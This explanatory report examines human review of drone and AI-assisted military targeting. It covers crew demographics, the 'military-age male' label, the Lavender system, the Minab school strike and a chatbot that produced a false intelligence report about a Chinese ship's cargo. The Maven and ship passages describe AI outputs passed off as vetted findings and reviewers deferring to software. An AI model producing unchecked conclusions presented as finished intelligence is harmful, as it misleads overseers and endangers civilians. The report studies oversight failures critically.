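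The almanac breaks down specialty codes by sex but ranks by race, so a reader can't use it to work out how many sensor operators or drone pilots are Black, Hispanic or Asian American. The Air Force's inspector general has matched race to job for pilots before, so a legislator could ask for the same table for 1U0 and each of the 18-series codes. The Air Force would have a fair reason to withhold some cells, because in a group of 16 test pilots with one woman, a table by race and sex would reveal her race to anyone who knew her job.

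### Why some people never reach the post

The inspector general's review recorded disparities but did not establish their causes. Other sources document some of the barriers, though nobody has shown how much each contributes to the figures for drone crews.

Height is the clearest example. Until May 2020, applicants for Air Force pilot training needed a waiver if they were shorter than 5 feet 4 inches or taller than 6 feet 5 inches. The Air Force estimated that this rule excluded about 44 percent of American women in their twenties. The rule was based on the size of cockpits, where a short pilot may not reach the pedals. Reaper pilots sit in an office chair in a ground station, but for years the rule helped decide who could become one. The Air Force took all its drone pilots from crewed aircraft until 2010, when it created a separate career for them, according to GAO.

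Women made up 7 percent of drone pilots shortly before the height limit was dropped and still 7 percent five years later. This suggests that height was no longer the main obstacle to women holding this post, if it ever was.

The pregnancy rules were also based on concerns about flying. Ejecting or suddenly losing cabin pressure can endanger a pregnant pilot, but drone crews in Nevada work on the ground. Until the Air Force relaxed its restrictions on pregnant drone crew members in 2019, a woman who became pregnant could lose months of operational experience that her next post might depend on.

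Women also leave flying posts earlier than men. The U.S. Air Force's *RFI #1*, a reply to the Pentagon's advisory committee on women in the services, says that fewer women than men stay in pilot and related officer jobs during the first 12 years. It suggests that women may have more ways to get a waiver from the long service these jobs require. Waivers might explain how women can leave early, but not why they want to. In the inspector general's survey, nearly half of the women said they faced barriers at work that their male colleagues did not. The survey covered the whole force, so conditions in drone units may be better or worse.

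Recruitment routes affect the racial makeup of drone pilots more than the gender makeup. An officer normally needs a university degree, while a sensor operator can enlist after school. Because Black personnel are concentrated in the enlisted ranks, reserving most drone pilot posts for officers excludes a larger share of them than of other personnel. This rule can't explain the shortage of women in the same way, because women make up a slightly larger share of officers than of enlisted personnel. Whatever keeps women from becoming drone pilots mostly happens when they choose an officer specialty or after they become officers.

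Opening more pilot posts to enlisted people might bring in more Black pilots, but it would not necessarily bring in more women. In December 2019, the Air Force's experiment with enlisted pilots had 69 people, none of them women.

### What changed in 2025

In a 2016 memo, the Air Force's leaders set diversity requirements for certain promotion pools and for the boards that choose commanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the memo listed flying and air battle management among the careers that had historically lacked diversity.

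In January 2025 President Trump ordered the armed forces to close their diversity programmes and stop giving preference by race or sex. The administration argued that the forces should select people on merit alone, and that the programmes divided them and distracted them from fighting. Critics replied that the programmes had helped to find rules that kept out capable people for no military reason. The height limit supports the critics on that point, at least for drones. In September, Hegseth ended the advisory committee on women, which had collected figures, such as those on retention, from the services every year.

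The first figures since then show no sudden fall. Women's share of officers across the Air Force and Space Force rose from 24.5 percent in September 2024 to 25.1 percent a year later. The Air Force Accessions Center's *FY 26 Recruiting Snapshot* reports that 20.9 percent of active-duty recruits in the 2025 fiscal year were women and 24 percent were Black. But someone who enlisted that year may not supervise anyone for several years, and a change in how boards choose commanders would take even longer to appear in the figures.

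Outsiders have lost some of the information they would need to notice it. The 2026 almanac says it did not receive data on the sex, race, ethnicity and education of generals in the active-duty Air Force and Space Force, or of anyone in the Air National Guard. It gives no reason, so the new policy may not be the cause. The missing Guard data matters here because Guard units fly Reapers. The almanac's list of specialty codes still counts 29 women among 220 Air Force generals, which fills part of the gap.

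### The women who watched the Gaza border

The Israeli army assigns the watching of border cameras almost entirely to young women doing their compulsory service. They sit in operations rooms near the fence, each responsible for a stretch of it, and report what they see. Since about 2008, women in some of these rooms have also operated remote-controlled machine guns mounted on towers along the Gaza fence. Press accounts describe them firing with an officer's permission, so the same woman may watch and fire while the officer decides whether she shoots.

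In the months before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, these lookouts reported unusual activity. Israel National News, relaying Army Radio, says an army inquiry into intelligence gathering on the border, overseen by the reserve colonel Barak Cohen, found that their warnings reached the command of the Gaza Division, its intelligence officer and the regional commanders. The division did not interpret the activity as preparation for an attack.

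These warnings reached people with the authority to act on them, unlike the screeners' doubts at Uruzgan. More direct communication between watchers and commanders would not have helped, because the commanders had already received the warnings and misread them.

Hours before the attack, the division received an intelligence alert and told the operations rooms to scan suspicious structures in Gaza and infantry soldiers to keep away from the fence. The inquiry also found that only three of the area's five surveillance balloons were working and the operations room at the Nahal Oz base stood where Hamas could see it. The lookouts had little protection when the attackers arrived. *Damning IDF probe*, by Bob, summarises a separate army investigation, which found that 53 soldiers were killed at the base, 16 of them women observers. According to JNS, the attackers abducted seven more.

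Some surviving lookouts and bereaved parents believe that officers would have listened if men had made the same reports. The findings relayed from Cohen's inquiry do not address this. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) describes the army's general inquiry, which found that the army had grossly underestimated Hamas. Officers who believed that Hamas could not mount such an attack might have dismissed a man's warning as well. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require comparing how the division treated similar warnings from men and women.

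The army may hold some of that evidence. Ynetnews' *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’* reports that the investigations released by the time of the article left out completed reports on the Gaza Division and on intelligence units such as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In those reports, mid-level officers made severe allegations about ignored warnings and complacency. Because the most relevant reports were withheld, the released investigations are better evidence of the failures they admit than of the absence of others.

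The October Council, a group formed by families affected by the attack, says the problem has continued. Its August report, described in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026), cites soldiers, lookouts and security officials who say that personnel still fear raising warnings. The council is campaigning for accountability, and its report is not an official finding. The army could answer it with records that show what lookouts reported in recent months, who read each report and what that person did next.

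## Ask how gender and race shape what operators see and whose judgment counts

A staffing table shows how many women hold a post, such as lookout on the Gaza border, but not how seriously anyone takes them. In The Good Robot's December 2025 podcast interview, *The Vulnerabilities of Drone Warfare with Amy Gaeta*, Gaeta says she studies gender as a structure. She looks more at how gender shapes the way people imagine, design and use a technology than at how women or men use it.

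Most research of this kind consists of small interview studies and theoretical arguments. It can help an investigator decide what to look for, but it rarely proves that gender or race changed a particular decision.

### Whom people picture at the controls

In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration chose six sites for research on how to fit unmanned aircraft into American airspace. Labuski and Olson (2018), in *‘There’s always a [white] man in the loop’*, analysed five focus groups they held at one of these sites. The participants, who included both drone users and non-users, discussed safety, privacy, security, freedom and the public good.

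*Study reveals unconscious gender and racial dynamics influence drone use*, from the researchers' own university, Virginia Tech, reports that participants consistently imagined the drone user as a man. They used words like "she" only after Labuski mentioned that she was a professor of women's and gender studies. When asked about risks, participants focused on trespassing and sexual spying rather than immigration, harassment or racial profiling. Many thought technical experts could solve the social problems.

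Labuski and Olson call this outlook "white technomasculinity". They mean that men display their manhood through technical skill, and that white men's concerns are treated as everyone's concerns.

Five groups at one civilian site can reveal a blind spot but not how common it is, least of all in the armed forces. The missing "she" is fairly weak evidence, because participants may have been describing the drone users they had met. The harms participants didn't mention matter more. A police force that consulted a similar group about a surveillance drone would hear a lot about back gardens and bedroom windows, and could then truthfully report that nobody had raised racial profiling. Readers of such a report should ask who was consulted. Labuski and Olson planned to study disadvantaged groups next, so their first study doesn't show what those groups would have said.

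### Whose courage counts

For *Grim Reapers*, Clark (2018) used LinkedIn to find former members of British Reaper crews, which consist of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence officer. Clark carried out 15 interviews of one to three hours, and only one interviewee was a woman. Clark let the interviewees choose what to emphasise, wrote down their words by hand and disguised some incidents.

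The crews gained status from their strikes. A man whom Clark calls Dan described meeting fast-jet pilots in a US Air Force bar who thought highly of themselves but had never been in combat. He would ask how many bombs they had dropped and mention that he had dropped five that week. Almost all the men said the best part of the job was saving lives, often those of the troops they watched over. One said it "broke [his] heart" to see young infantrymen vomit with fear before leaving camp.

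The crews' safety counted against them. One interviewee said others saw them as dodging the war, and people ridiculed their complaints about burnout. Earlier scholars had disagreed about whether drones make armed forces seem less manly, because the crews face no danger, or more manly, because they kill with superior technology. Clark argues that the same crews seem both less and more manly at once. She uses ghosts as a metaphor for old ideals, such as the duel between equals, that still affect how people judge crews who fight from office chairs.

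Dan's boast is a warning sign for anyone assessing a human check on strikes. If crews earn respect by dropping bombs, a sensor operator earns none for talking the pilot out of a bad strike. The wish to protect troops can also push crews toward striking, as the drone pilot's account of Uruzgan suggests.

Clark's interviews don't show that either motive changed a decision, and people who agree to be interviewed because they want to set the record straight may be unusually proud of their work. An investigator could look for better evidence in performance reports and award citations. If these list strikes but never mention one that somebody rightly stopped, the unit is rewarding people for carrying out strikes but not for stopping them, although it claims to leave both decisions to human judgment.

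Bayard de Volo (2016), in *Unmanned?*, asks how drone warfare changes ideas about gender, reversing the usual question of how ideas about gender shape war. She argues that unease about drones comes partly from a ranking of men that puts the combatant who risks his life at the top.

Bayard de Volo cites several news reports about the Distinguished Warfare Medal, which the Pentagon announced in February 2013. Drone crews could have received it for affecting combat from a distance. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, an American veterans' group, complained that it would outrank the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. Two months after announcing the medal, the Pentagon cancelled it and chose instead to create a small attachment for existing medals.

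Gender is only one possible explanation for the dispute, since a woman wounded in Iraq could have made the same complaint as a man. But the dispute suggests that many people reserve the word "courage" for physical danger. An operator also needs courage to resist pressure from everyone on the radio to fire at a doubtful target, but is less likely to get a medal for it than someone who faces physical danger.

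### Who is "the human"?

Lauren Wilcox, a scholar of gender and international politics, questions the idea of the human on which all these promises depend. Her argument runs through the 2017 article *Embodying algorithmic war* and a 2023 book chapter, *No Humans in the Loop*, and has roughly five steps:

1. An official who promises a human in the loop assumes that this person stands apart from the machine and can correct it.
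2. Drone operators don't stand apart. They perceive people through cameras, data and categories, so their judgment is partly a product of the equipment.
3. Western thinkers modelled "the human" on a rational white man and ranked other people as less than fully human.
4. That ranking can affect people at both ends of the weapon. It influences whose judgment counts as human judgment, and whose life counts as a human life.
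5. Adding a human therefore does not remove prejudice, and neither does handing the decision to an algorithm.

The second step fits Uruzgan well, since the crew and the screeners interpreted ambiguous video using categories the military had given them. But no algorithm was involved, so the case is better evidence about people who work through a checklist than about people who work with algorithms.

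The third step is a claim about the history of ideas, and the laws of slavery and empire strongly support it. BISA (2026), an abstract from the British International Studies Association's June 2026 conference, extends the claim. It argues that people imagine the robot in relation to the enslaved labourer, and that the terror of "killer robots" lies in being turned into an object, as colonised people were.

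The fourth step is the hardest to establish, because we can't infer what an officer in Kandahar was thinking from the history of an idea. The screeners and the lawyer had inherited the same idea of the human as the crew, yet they reached better conclusions. Wilcox could reply that their judgment did not count, which is part of her point, but the screeners' distance from the troops and the lawyer's lack of authority would also explain why it didn't. As with the Gaza lookouts, an investigator would need a comparison, in this case with how the same command treated similar warnings about a different group of people.

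*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Women and International Law*, makes a narrower version of the argument that is easier to check. It uses liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism to ask which humans take part in controlling a weapon's development and use, and which are absent. It argues that diplomats negotiated over "meaningful human control" without reflecting on who those humans were. A legislator can apply this by asking who wrote a system's requirements, who tested it and who could reject it.

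The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller agrees that critics of autonomous weapons idealise the human, but in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) he argues that armed forces may use such a weapon wherever it can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks autonomous weapons may not meet that standard in dense cities for decades, if ever, but he contrasts cities with combat in the air and at sea.

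*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's work, replies that critics don't need to idealise soldiers. They object that a machine cannot understand human situations, is not sensitive to vulnerability and has no conception of the value of life. This answers the charge of romanticism well, but people do not always use these capacities, so Heller is right to ask how soldiers actually behave. His comparison needs an honest record of how often human soldiers kill civilians, and that record depends on which of the dead the military counts as civilians.

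### How "military-age male" turns a man into a suspect

Shoker's doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2018), traces one of the categories behind that count through the Bush and Obama administrations. A "military-age male" is any boy or man who appears to be 16 or older. The term alludes to the draft, but officially it does not mean "combatant", and it covers shopkeepers and students who have never held a weapon.

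The label "military-age male" can make ordinary facts look like evidence. When an analyst logs a man on a screen this way, the label adds nothing to what the analyst saw, but it makes the man sound like a soldier. If twenty more men join him in three vehicles, the log seems to describe a military unit on the move, although it would read the same if they were going to a wedding. After a strike, someone may then count the dead men as combatants because of their sex and age. That makes the strike look accurate, so nobody has a reason to question the label next time.

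The best defence of the category "military-age male" is that most insurgents are men, so sex and age carry some information, but not much. Suppose that 40,000 people live in a district, 10,000 of them are males aged 16 or over, and 200 of those males are the only fighters. A person chosen at random has a 0.5 percent chance of being a fighter. For a military-age male the chance is 2 percent, which is four times as high, but 98 of every 100 such males are still civilians. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, requires commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. Sex and age alone come nowhere near meeting that standard.

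In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after they were dead. Shoker points out that the Bush administration had also used the category extensively. She compares two later counts of deaths from American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015:

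| Count | Civilians killed | Minimum total killed |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 64 to 116 | 2,436 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 380 to 801 | 2,753 |

The government and the Bureau, a British news organisation, nearly agreed on how many people had died but disagreed about how many were civilians. By the lowest figures, civilians made up less than 3 percent of the dead in the government's count and about 14 percent in the Bureau's. Shoker attributes the gap to the decision whether to count boys and men as civilians.

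This definition probably explains part of the gap. But when the government released its figures in 2016, it denied treating every military-age male near a target as a combatant. It also had intelligence that the journalists lacked, and the journalists could use local reports that officials may have discounted. Without the file on each dead man, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

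The category also depends on an old assumption about women. According to Shoker, the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius gave women civilian status because he thought they were intellectually deficient. Modern crews can sort people on a screen the same way without sharing his opinion. The sorting fails if they get someone's sex wrong, which is easy to do from the air.

In *The Drone Interface*, Edney-Browne (2020) examines such mistakes and the tendency to treat a person whose sex is unclear as a man in disguise. Her thesis draws on 2017 interviews with veterans of the American drone programme and with Afghans who had lived under the drones. She argues that drone violence reproduces racism and sexism in both Afghanistan and the United States.

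An investigator should ask for the written definition of every label in the observation log. For each man the log describes as hostile, the military should be able to produce evidence besides his sex and age. The investigator should also check whether the casualty report counts any adult men as civilians. If a strike on a busy street killed women, children and twelve men, and the report lists all twelve men as fighters, the military should explain how it knew they were.

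### Would operators refuse if they saw the victims as people?

Artists in north-western Pakistan laid out a huge portrait of a child for drone operators to see from above. The child had lost both parents and two younger siblings in an American drone attack. The artists called the project *Not a Bug Splat*, after military slang for people killed from the air. They hoped an operator who saw a child's face would hesitate to fire.

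Adelman (2020), in *The Limits of Recognition*, doubts that this approach works. She rejects many campaigners' assumptions that screens hide the humanity of the people on them and that operators who recognised it would be unable or unwilling to kill. She cites the high rate of post-traumatic stress among drone operators as evidence that they are aware of what they are doing. Recognition can even put people in danger, because a drone crew has to recognise a living human before it can target one.

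The Uruzgan crew's response to the reports of children partly supports her argument. It is less clear whether they would have acted the same way if they had seen the children's faces.

Adelman's other objection is that appealing to the operator's conscience makes one person responsible for preventing the strike and distracts from the policies and institutions that sent the drone. The appeal also leaves the operator with the power to decide who counts as human, while the person on the ground can only wait to be recognised. Adelman opposes drone warfare and criticises this strategy because she fears it is failing.

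Recognition does sometimes change what people do. Edney-Browne describes Chris Antal, a US Army chaplain who attended ceremonies at Kandahar for dead American soldiers. As he saluted the caskets he could see drones taking off, and he began thinking about the Afghans and Pakistanis whose deaths nobody honoured. In April 2016 he resigned in protest at the drone programme. But Antal was not part of a drone crew, and he resigned years after those ceremonies. His case is good evidence that people can be moved by the deaths of distant victims, but not that this will happen in the few minutes before a strike.

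### Does the public care about a target's skin colour?

Recognizing targets as human might still matter to voters, even if it rarely stops an operator. Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* argues that seeing people as less than human is both a cause and an effect of public support for new weapons. Several scholars go further and argue that Americans support drone strikes because the victims are mostly brown or black. This is hard to check against real strikes because the United States has rarely used drones against anyone else.

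In February 2023, Lushenko, Carter and Bose, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, tested the idea with a survey experiment. Each participant, an American citizen, read about an imaginary strike. The researchers varied two things at random:

- **Location:** Estonia, Peru, South Africa or no named country.
- **Image of the target:** a drone photograph altered to show a person with brown, black or white skin, or a black-and-white image like those from an infrared sensor, in which the skin had no identifiable colour.

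Participants then rated their support for the president's use of a drone strike on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

Participants were most supportive of strikes when they knew neither the target's skin colour nor the location, and largely disapproved when they had these details. Neither detail affected support in the way critics had predicted. People who scored high on a standard measure of racial resentment were more likely to support strikes, whatever the target's skin colour. Views on the use of force, the quality of the intelligence and the likely harm to civilians also mattered.

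The experiment is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the simple claim that Americans approve of a strike because the target looks brown or black. But the article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so readers can't tell whether the survey could have detected a modest bias. Americans also don't expect drone strikes in the three countries named, so the survey might have missed a prejudice linked to Yemen or Afghanistan, or to the word "terrorist".

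The experiment also measured what the public thinks of a strike, which may be different from what an operator sees. Still, sparse information increased support in the experiment, and it may do so elsewhere. Drone crews often work with infrared images, and officials often describe the dead only as "terrorists" or "extremists". A legislator who receives a grey video clip and a one-word description should ask for more information before approving of a strike.

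### Would a more diverse crew decide differently?

A more diverse crew would follow the same rules of engagement and work from the same video and labels. If told to count military-age males, it would probably count about as many as a less diverse crew would. In the film *Eye in the Sky*, which Adelman discusses, the officer who presses hardest for a strike that will probably kill a girl is a woman.

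In *Unmanned?*, a study of how films portray American drone operators, Bjerre looks at this film and two others with mixed crews. The films raise moral dilemmas, but Bjerre argues that they still present the white male operator as courageous and as a potential saviour of innocent women and children. On that reading, adding a woman to the crew can make a strike look more thoughtful without changing why it happens.

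Some feminist organisations therefore want to change much more than who operates these systems. *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (CFFP), discusses Israel's use of AI in Gaza and contrasts a human in the loop with meaningful human control. In a submission to the United Nations the same year, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) called prohibition of military AI "the only responsible path". On that view, selecting operators more fairly would only make a wrongful system look more respectable.

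The case for diversity is stronger for the people who write the labels, choose the tests and decide which complaints to investigate, because they have more time and freedom than a crew in the middle of a mission. Someone who has experienced racial profiling might have named it as a risk in Labuski and Olson's focus groups, but one person should not have to speak for everyone of the same race. Jadaliyya's *Damage Control* raises a similar concern about who produces research on drones and why. Edney-Browne's interviews with Afghans partly address this concern, since much of the other research is about operators, officials or the American public.

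An armed force could test directly how wording and reviewers' backgrounds affect strike recommendations. It could show the same archived footage to a few hundred qualified reviewers, describing the people in it as "military-age males" to half of them and as "men, status unknown" to the rest. It would then record each reviewer's gender and race, and whether they recommended a strike, asked for more information or objected. If the wording changed answers across all groups, the force should rewrite its labels first. If reviewers of different backgrounds answered differently about the same footage, it would have a reason to consider background when staffing shifts.

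## Check whether the reviewer could refuse, and would

A reviewer in an experiment with archived footage has time to study it and can object without risk. In a war, the same person may have forty more targets to review that morning and a commander who wants them all approved. A reviewer who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse gives only nominal approval, even if they are an expert and mean well.

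In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told them, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She is right, but a quick approval doesn't show a lack of control either, because some cases are easy. To tell whether the reviewers had control, an investigator has to find out how they worked.

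### Five questions about the review

1. How long did the reviewer spend on each case? Ask for the shortest times as well as the average, which can hide one long argument and a hundred cases that nobody opened.
2. What could the reviewer see that did not come from the software? A second screen that draws on the same database is not a second source.
3. Did a refusal stop the strike? If it only sends the target to a more obliging colleague, the reviewer is giving advice. The lawyer at Kandahar gave good advice on the Uruzgan convoy, and it never reached the man who ordered the strike.
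4. What happened to the last person who refused? Rules rarely punish refusal openly, so look at performance reports and transfers. Contractors have more to fear, as the lead screener at Uruzgan explained to investigators.
5. How many cases did reviewers refuse, and what reasons did they write down?

The number of refusals means little without an estimate of how many cases were wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names on a list don't belong there. If the reviewers refuse five, they have wrongly approved at least 95. If only five names were wrong, the same five refusals could all be correct, with none missed. A low number can also mean that someone removed the wrong cases before the review.

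Planting cases with known answers can test whether a reviewer would refuse. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a bag that doesn't contain one. An armed force could do the same in exercises, where no pilot could be sent a planted target to strike.

People who defend human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty on 26 September 1983 when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Arab News recounts that he broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed attack, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The alert was a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

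Petrov had only minutes, but he had evidence that did not come from the satellites. He knew how a nuclear war would probably begin, and ground radars had detected nothing. He also had the authority to make the report. He did less well on the last two questions, since his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. People remember him because he was right, but the same reasoning would have led an officer to dismiss a small, real attack.

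Thirty years later he told the BBC, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." A military that promises human review is promising that the next person on shift will judge as well as he did.

### How long a thousand targets take

The table shows how long one reviewer, or one stage of review, would need for a thousand targets, roughly the number American forces hit on the first day of the war against Iran. The figures are illustrative because the Pentagon has not published how many reviewers it had or how long they spent.

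| Time per target | Total | People needed to finish in 24 hours without rest | People needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Under 6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 | 250 |

The planners had more time for each decision than the average of 86 seconds between strikes. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, treats that average as the decision time, which would be right if a single team had approved every target in turn on the day itself. But officials told Bloomberg that the planners assessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, much less time than such work would normally have taken, because negotiations had collapsed. In three days, fourteen people working eight hours a day could spend 20 minutes on each of a thousand targets.

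Reviewing the targets takes longer if each one also needs a specialist. If the same command has two lawyers and each target needs 20 minutes of legal advice, the lawyers will need about three weeks to finish. An official who says that lawyers reviewed every target should therefore be able to say how many lawyers there were.

### Lavender: 20 seconds for a name

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel used a system called Lavender to find suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved in using such software. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in an opinion piece reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

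According to +972, officers mainly checked whether the target was a man, because Hamas has no women in its military wing. This is the "military-age male" category again, used as a safety check. It catches the error if Lavender has picked a woman, but a male teacher whose phone habits resemble a fighter's would pass.

The officers also said that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were not members of the military wing. The reposted piece says the Israeli military conceded this, but +972 attributed the figure to its own sources and to an internal check of a few hundred cases. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and all 100 belong to men, a human who approves each name after checking only that the target is male is in the loop for all 1,000 decisions but removes none of the errors.

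The officer's own figures don't quite show that he was short of time, since 60 names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, or his superiors may have wanted names faster than he could study them, and the piece does describe an intense demand for targets. Either way, somebody decided that 20 seconds was enough, and an investigator should look for that decision because it probably matters more than any single approval.

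The Israeli army denied the central claim, telling the *Guardian* in 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Some outside researchers also doubt the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a *Washington Post* investigation in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* and say that early reports of strike decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

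These positions are closer than they look, because if commanders decided in advance that a certain score was good enough, an officer who saw that score had little left to decide. But the footnote does not explain why an officer would be mistaken about his own working day, and six anonymous accounts can't establish what was normal across an army. Computer logs of when each officer opened and approved each name would settle most of the disagreement, but only the army could release them.

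One officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Grief probably does make people worse at deciding whom to kill. But people also set the rules that the machine applied. The same opinion piece says that the army accepted up to 20 expected civilian deaths for one suspected low-level fighter, a rule that software would have carried out even if it worked perfectly.

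### The school in Minab: old data

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data to help staff find and rank targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

Strikes on the first day hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission said that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News' reporting of at least 156 deaths, and Military Times reports at least 168.

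President Trump at first said, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the school strike. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and in October its leaders planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

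Public sources are enough, without a leak, to show that the building was a school and that the military could have found this out. It had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

The contents of the American database are known only from leaks, though the leaks agree with each other. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, says the military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*,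 relaying the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. It is reasonable to accept this account unless the Pentagon's report contradicts it.

This kind of error is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old location.

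Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab target and remained highly confident throughout that it was military. If five reviewers work from separate evidence and each has an even chance of missing an error, only one error in 32 gets past them all. But reviewers who all trust the same wrong label can all miss the error together, and adding a sixth who trusts that label doesn't help.

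Most of the people whose job was to question the label were gone. According to Bloomberg, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. In May the Pentagon's inspector general had described the same problem across the department. Staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a system to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

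### The school in Minab: what nobody outside knows about the AI

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ. Bloomberg's sources said the software had recommended the school's site for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reported the views of former officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

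All of them could be right. People may have put the compound on the list years ago, and Maven may then have ranked it, with the old label attached, for the first day of the war. But outsiders don't know whether the software examined the site or just passed the label along, or whether the reviewers would have looked harder without the software. AI would have been involved in each case, but the remedy would be different.

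Bloomberg also reported that some military personnel expected Maven to detect inconsistent or out-of-date intelligence, while Palantir says that finding such deficiencies is not its responsibility. This may matter more than the recommendation, because if reviewers were less careful because they thought the software had checked the record, and Palantir thought the military had, then possibly nobody did. A procurement officer can prevent this by specifying in the contract who checks the age of the data.

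In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably correct, and his view is compatible with every account above. It is more useful to ask whether any reviewer could have discovered the playground from the material on the screen. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but someone with a current photograph and no older one to compare it with would have had little reason to object.

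### A false report about a Chinese ship

The mistake at Minab began with a record that people had failed to update. In another incident from the same war, the software apparently produced the mistake. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of faulty intelligence. The story rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the order of events:

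1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
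5. Officials took a closer look at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and discovered that it was wrong.

The third step caused much of the harm, because officers who receive a report in the usual format assume that someone has done the usual work. In the Uruzgan case, it took several people and some hours for the description to change from "two possible children" to an adolescent. Here one analyst with a chatbot and a template turned a guess into a finding, and readers had no sign that they should question it.

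Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, says there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). AI makes it much easier for them to be confident, and harder to see the source.

The incident is also evidence for human review, since people stopped the operation. But the public doesn't know what made them look more closely or how they found the error, so it can't tell whether this was a routine check or luck. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was commercial, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgment about how China would have reacted.

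Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source familiar with military policy who said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Every intelligence report should state which parts came from AI, and the person approving an operation should be able to open the original documents.

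### Do people correct machines when they can?

The reviewers at Minab apparently lacked the evidence to object. Psychologists and political scientists have studied what people do when they have such evidence.

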